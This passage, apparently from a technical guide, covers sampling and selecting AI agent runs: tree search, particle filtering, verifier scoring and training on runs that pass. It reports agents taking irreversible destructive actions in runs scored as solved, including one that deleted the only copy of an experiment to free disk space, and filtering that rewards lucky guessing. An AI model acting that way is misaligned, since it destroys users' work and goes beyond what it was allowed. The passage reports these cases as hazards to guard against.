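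In a separate set of single runs, always choosing the better of the two attempts would have raised success by another 7.4 points on average, and by 18.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 on the telecom tasks. That model's checks on those tasks gave wrong attempts slightly higher scores than correct ones, so the agent often had a good attempt that the harness couldn't identify.

### Branching in the middle of a run

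Starting every attempt from the beginning repeats steps that were already correct. Tree search avoids this by branching partway through an attempt. The harness samples several actions from one state, runs each in its own copy of the environment, and scores the resulting states. It continues from the highest-scoring one and can return to another if that branch later goes badly.

Particle filtering moves a fixed number of partial runs forward together. After every few steps, the harness scores them and draws a new set in proportion to their scores. With eight runs, a run with half of the total score gets about four copies, while one with a hundredth will probably be dropped. This directs more computation to good partial runs. But after a few rounds, all eight may continue from the same early run and share any mistake in it.

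Both methods depend on scoring unfinished work, which is harder than scoring a result. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* proposes its score as a measure of progress and reports how steadily the score rises from step to step, where 1 means it rises every time. This measure averaged 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a run will succeed, and a harness would have to compare how high the scores are.

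Where a run branches also matters, because branches that start after a mistake all inherit it. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents' next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, though some of this difference probably reflects harder tasks. As a judge, GPT-5.5 located the first mistake to within three steps in only about half of the failed runs. A harness that uses such a judge should therefore branch several steps before the one the judge identifies.

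Each branch needs its own copy of the files, databases and running programs. The AgentRewind experiment showed that copying only the conversation isn't enough.

### Training on the runs that pass

A developer can also use sampled runs to train the agent. The agent attempts many tasks, a test removes the failed runs, and training makes the actions in the remaining runs more likely. The trained agent may then do better in a single attempt, without the extra computation of sampling several.

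Filtering can keep runs that passed by luck. Suppose the calendar agent guesses a client's time zone in 70% of runs and asks in 30%. If 80% of its guesses are right and asking always works, then out of every 100 runs, 56 that guessed and 30 that asked will pass the test. About 65% of the training examples will still show the agent guessing. If nobody in the training environment can answer the agent's questions, the runs that ask will fail and all the examples will show guesses.

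Runs that solve the task often contain mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found at least one mistake in 44% of the successful software runs and 23% of the successful terminal runs. In between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved, depending on which model judged them, the agent also took a destructive action that could not be undone. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Training on that run would make such deletions more likely.

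Removing every run that contains a mistake also removes examples of the agent recovering. A possible compromise is to leave the mistake in the text but train only on the steps that repair it. This requires a verifier that can locate the mistake, and finding the exact step is still difficult.

Faulty tests also discard good runs. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang warn that training on defective tasks as if the agent had caused the failures adds noise that harms what it learns. Before training, a developer should check the tasks that no run solves, since they may be defective.

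### When to sample whole trajectories

Whole-trajectory selection suits work that the harness can copy and throw away. Software repair is a good example, because each run can have its own copy of the code and the project's tests can reject many bad results. Until it has chosen a run, the harness has to hold back messages, payments and other actions that it can't undo. Otherwise, five attempts at booking a call could send Reyes five invitations.

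Before adding runs, the builder should measure the test by labelling a sample of correct and wrong runs from the agent's own tasks and counting how many of each the test accepts. If it accepts 80% of the correct runs and 70% of the wrong ones, filtering with it raises a 50% success rate only to 53%. Improving the test would then help more than adding runs. Extra runs also don't help on tasks where every attempt gives the same result, which was the case for 53 of the 89 tasks that Sun and colleagues used.

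Isolated copies cause a problem when only a person knows the missing information. A run working in a copy of the calendar can't contact the real Reyes, so if it stops to ask about her time zone, it will look unfinished beside four that have booked 15:00. The harness should treat that question as a possible result and pass it to the consultant before choosing a booking.
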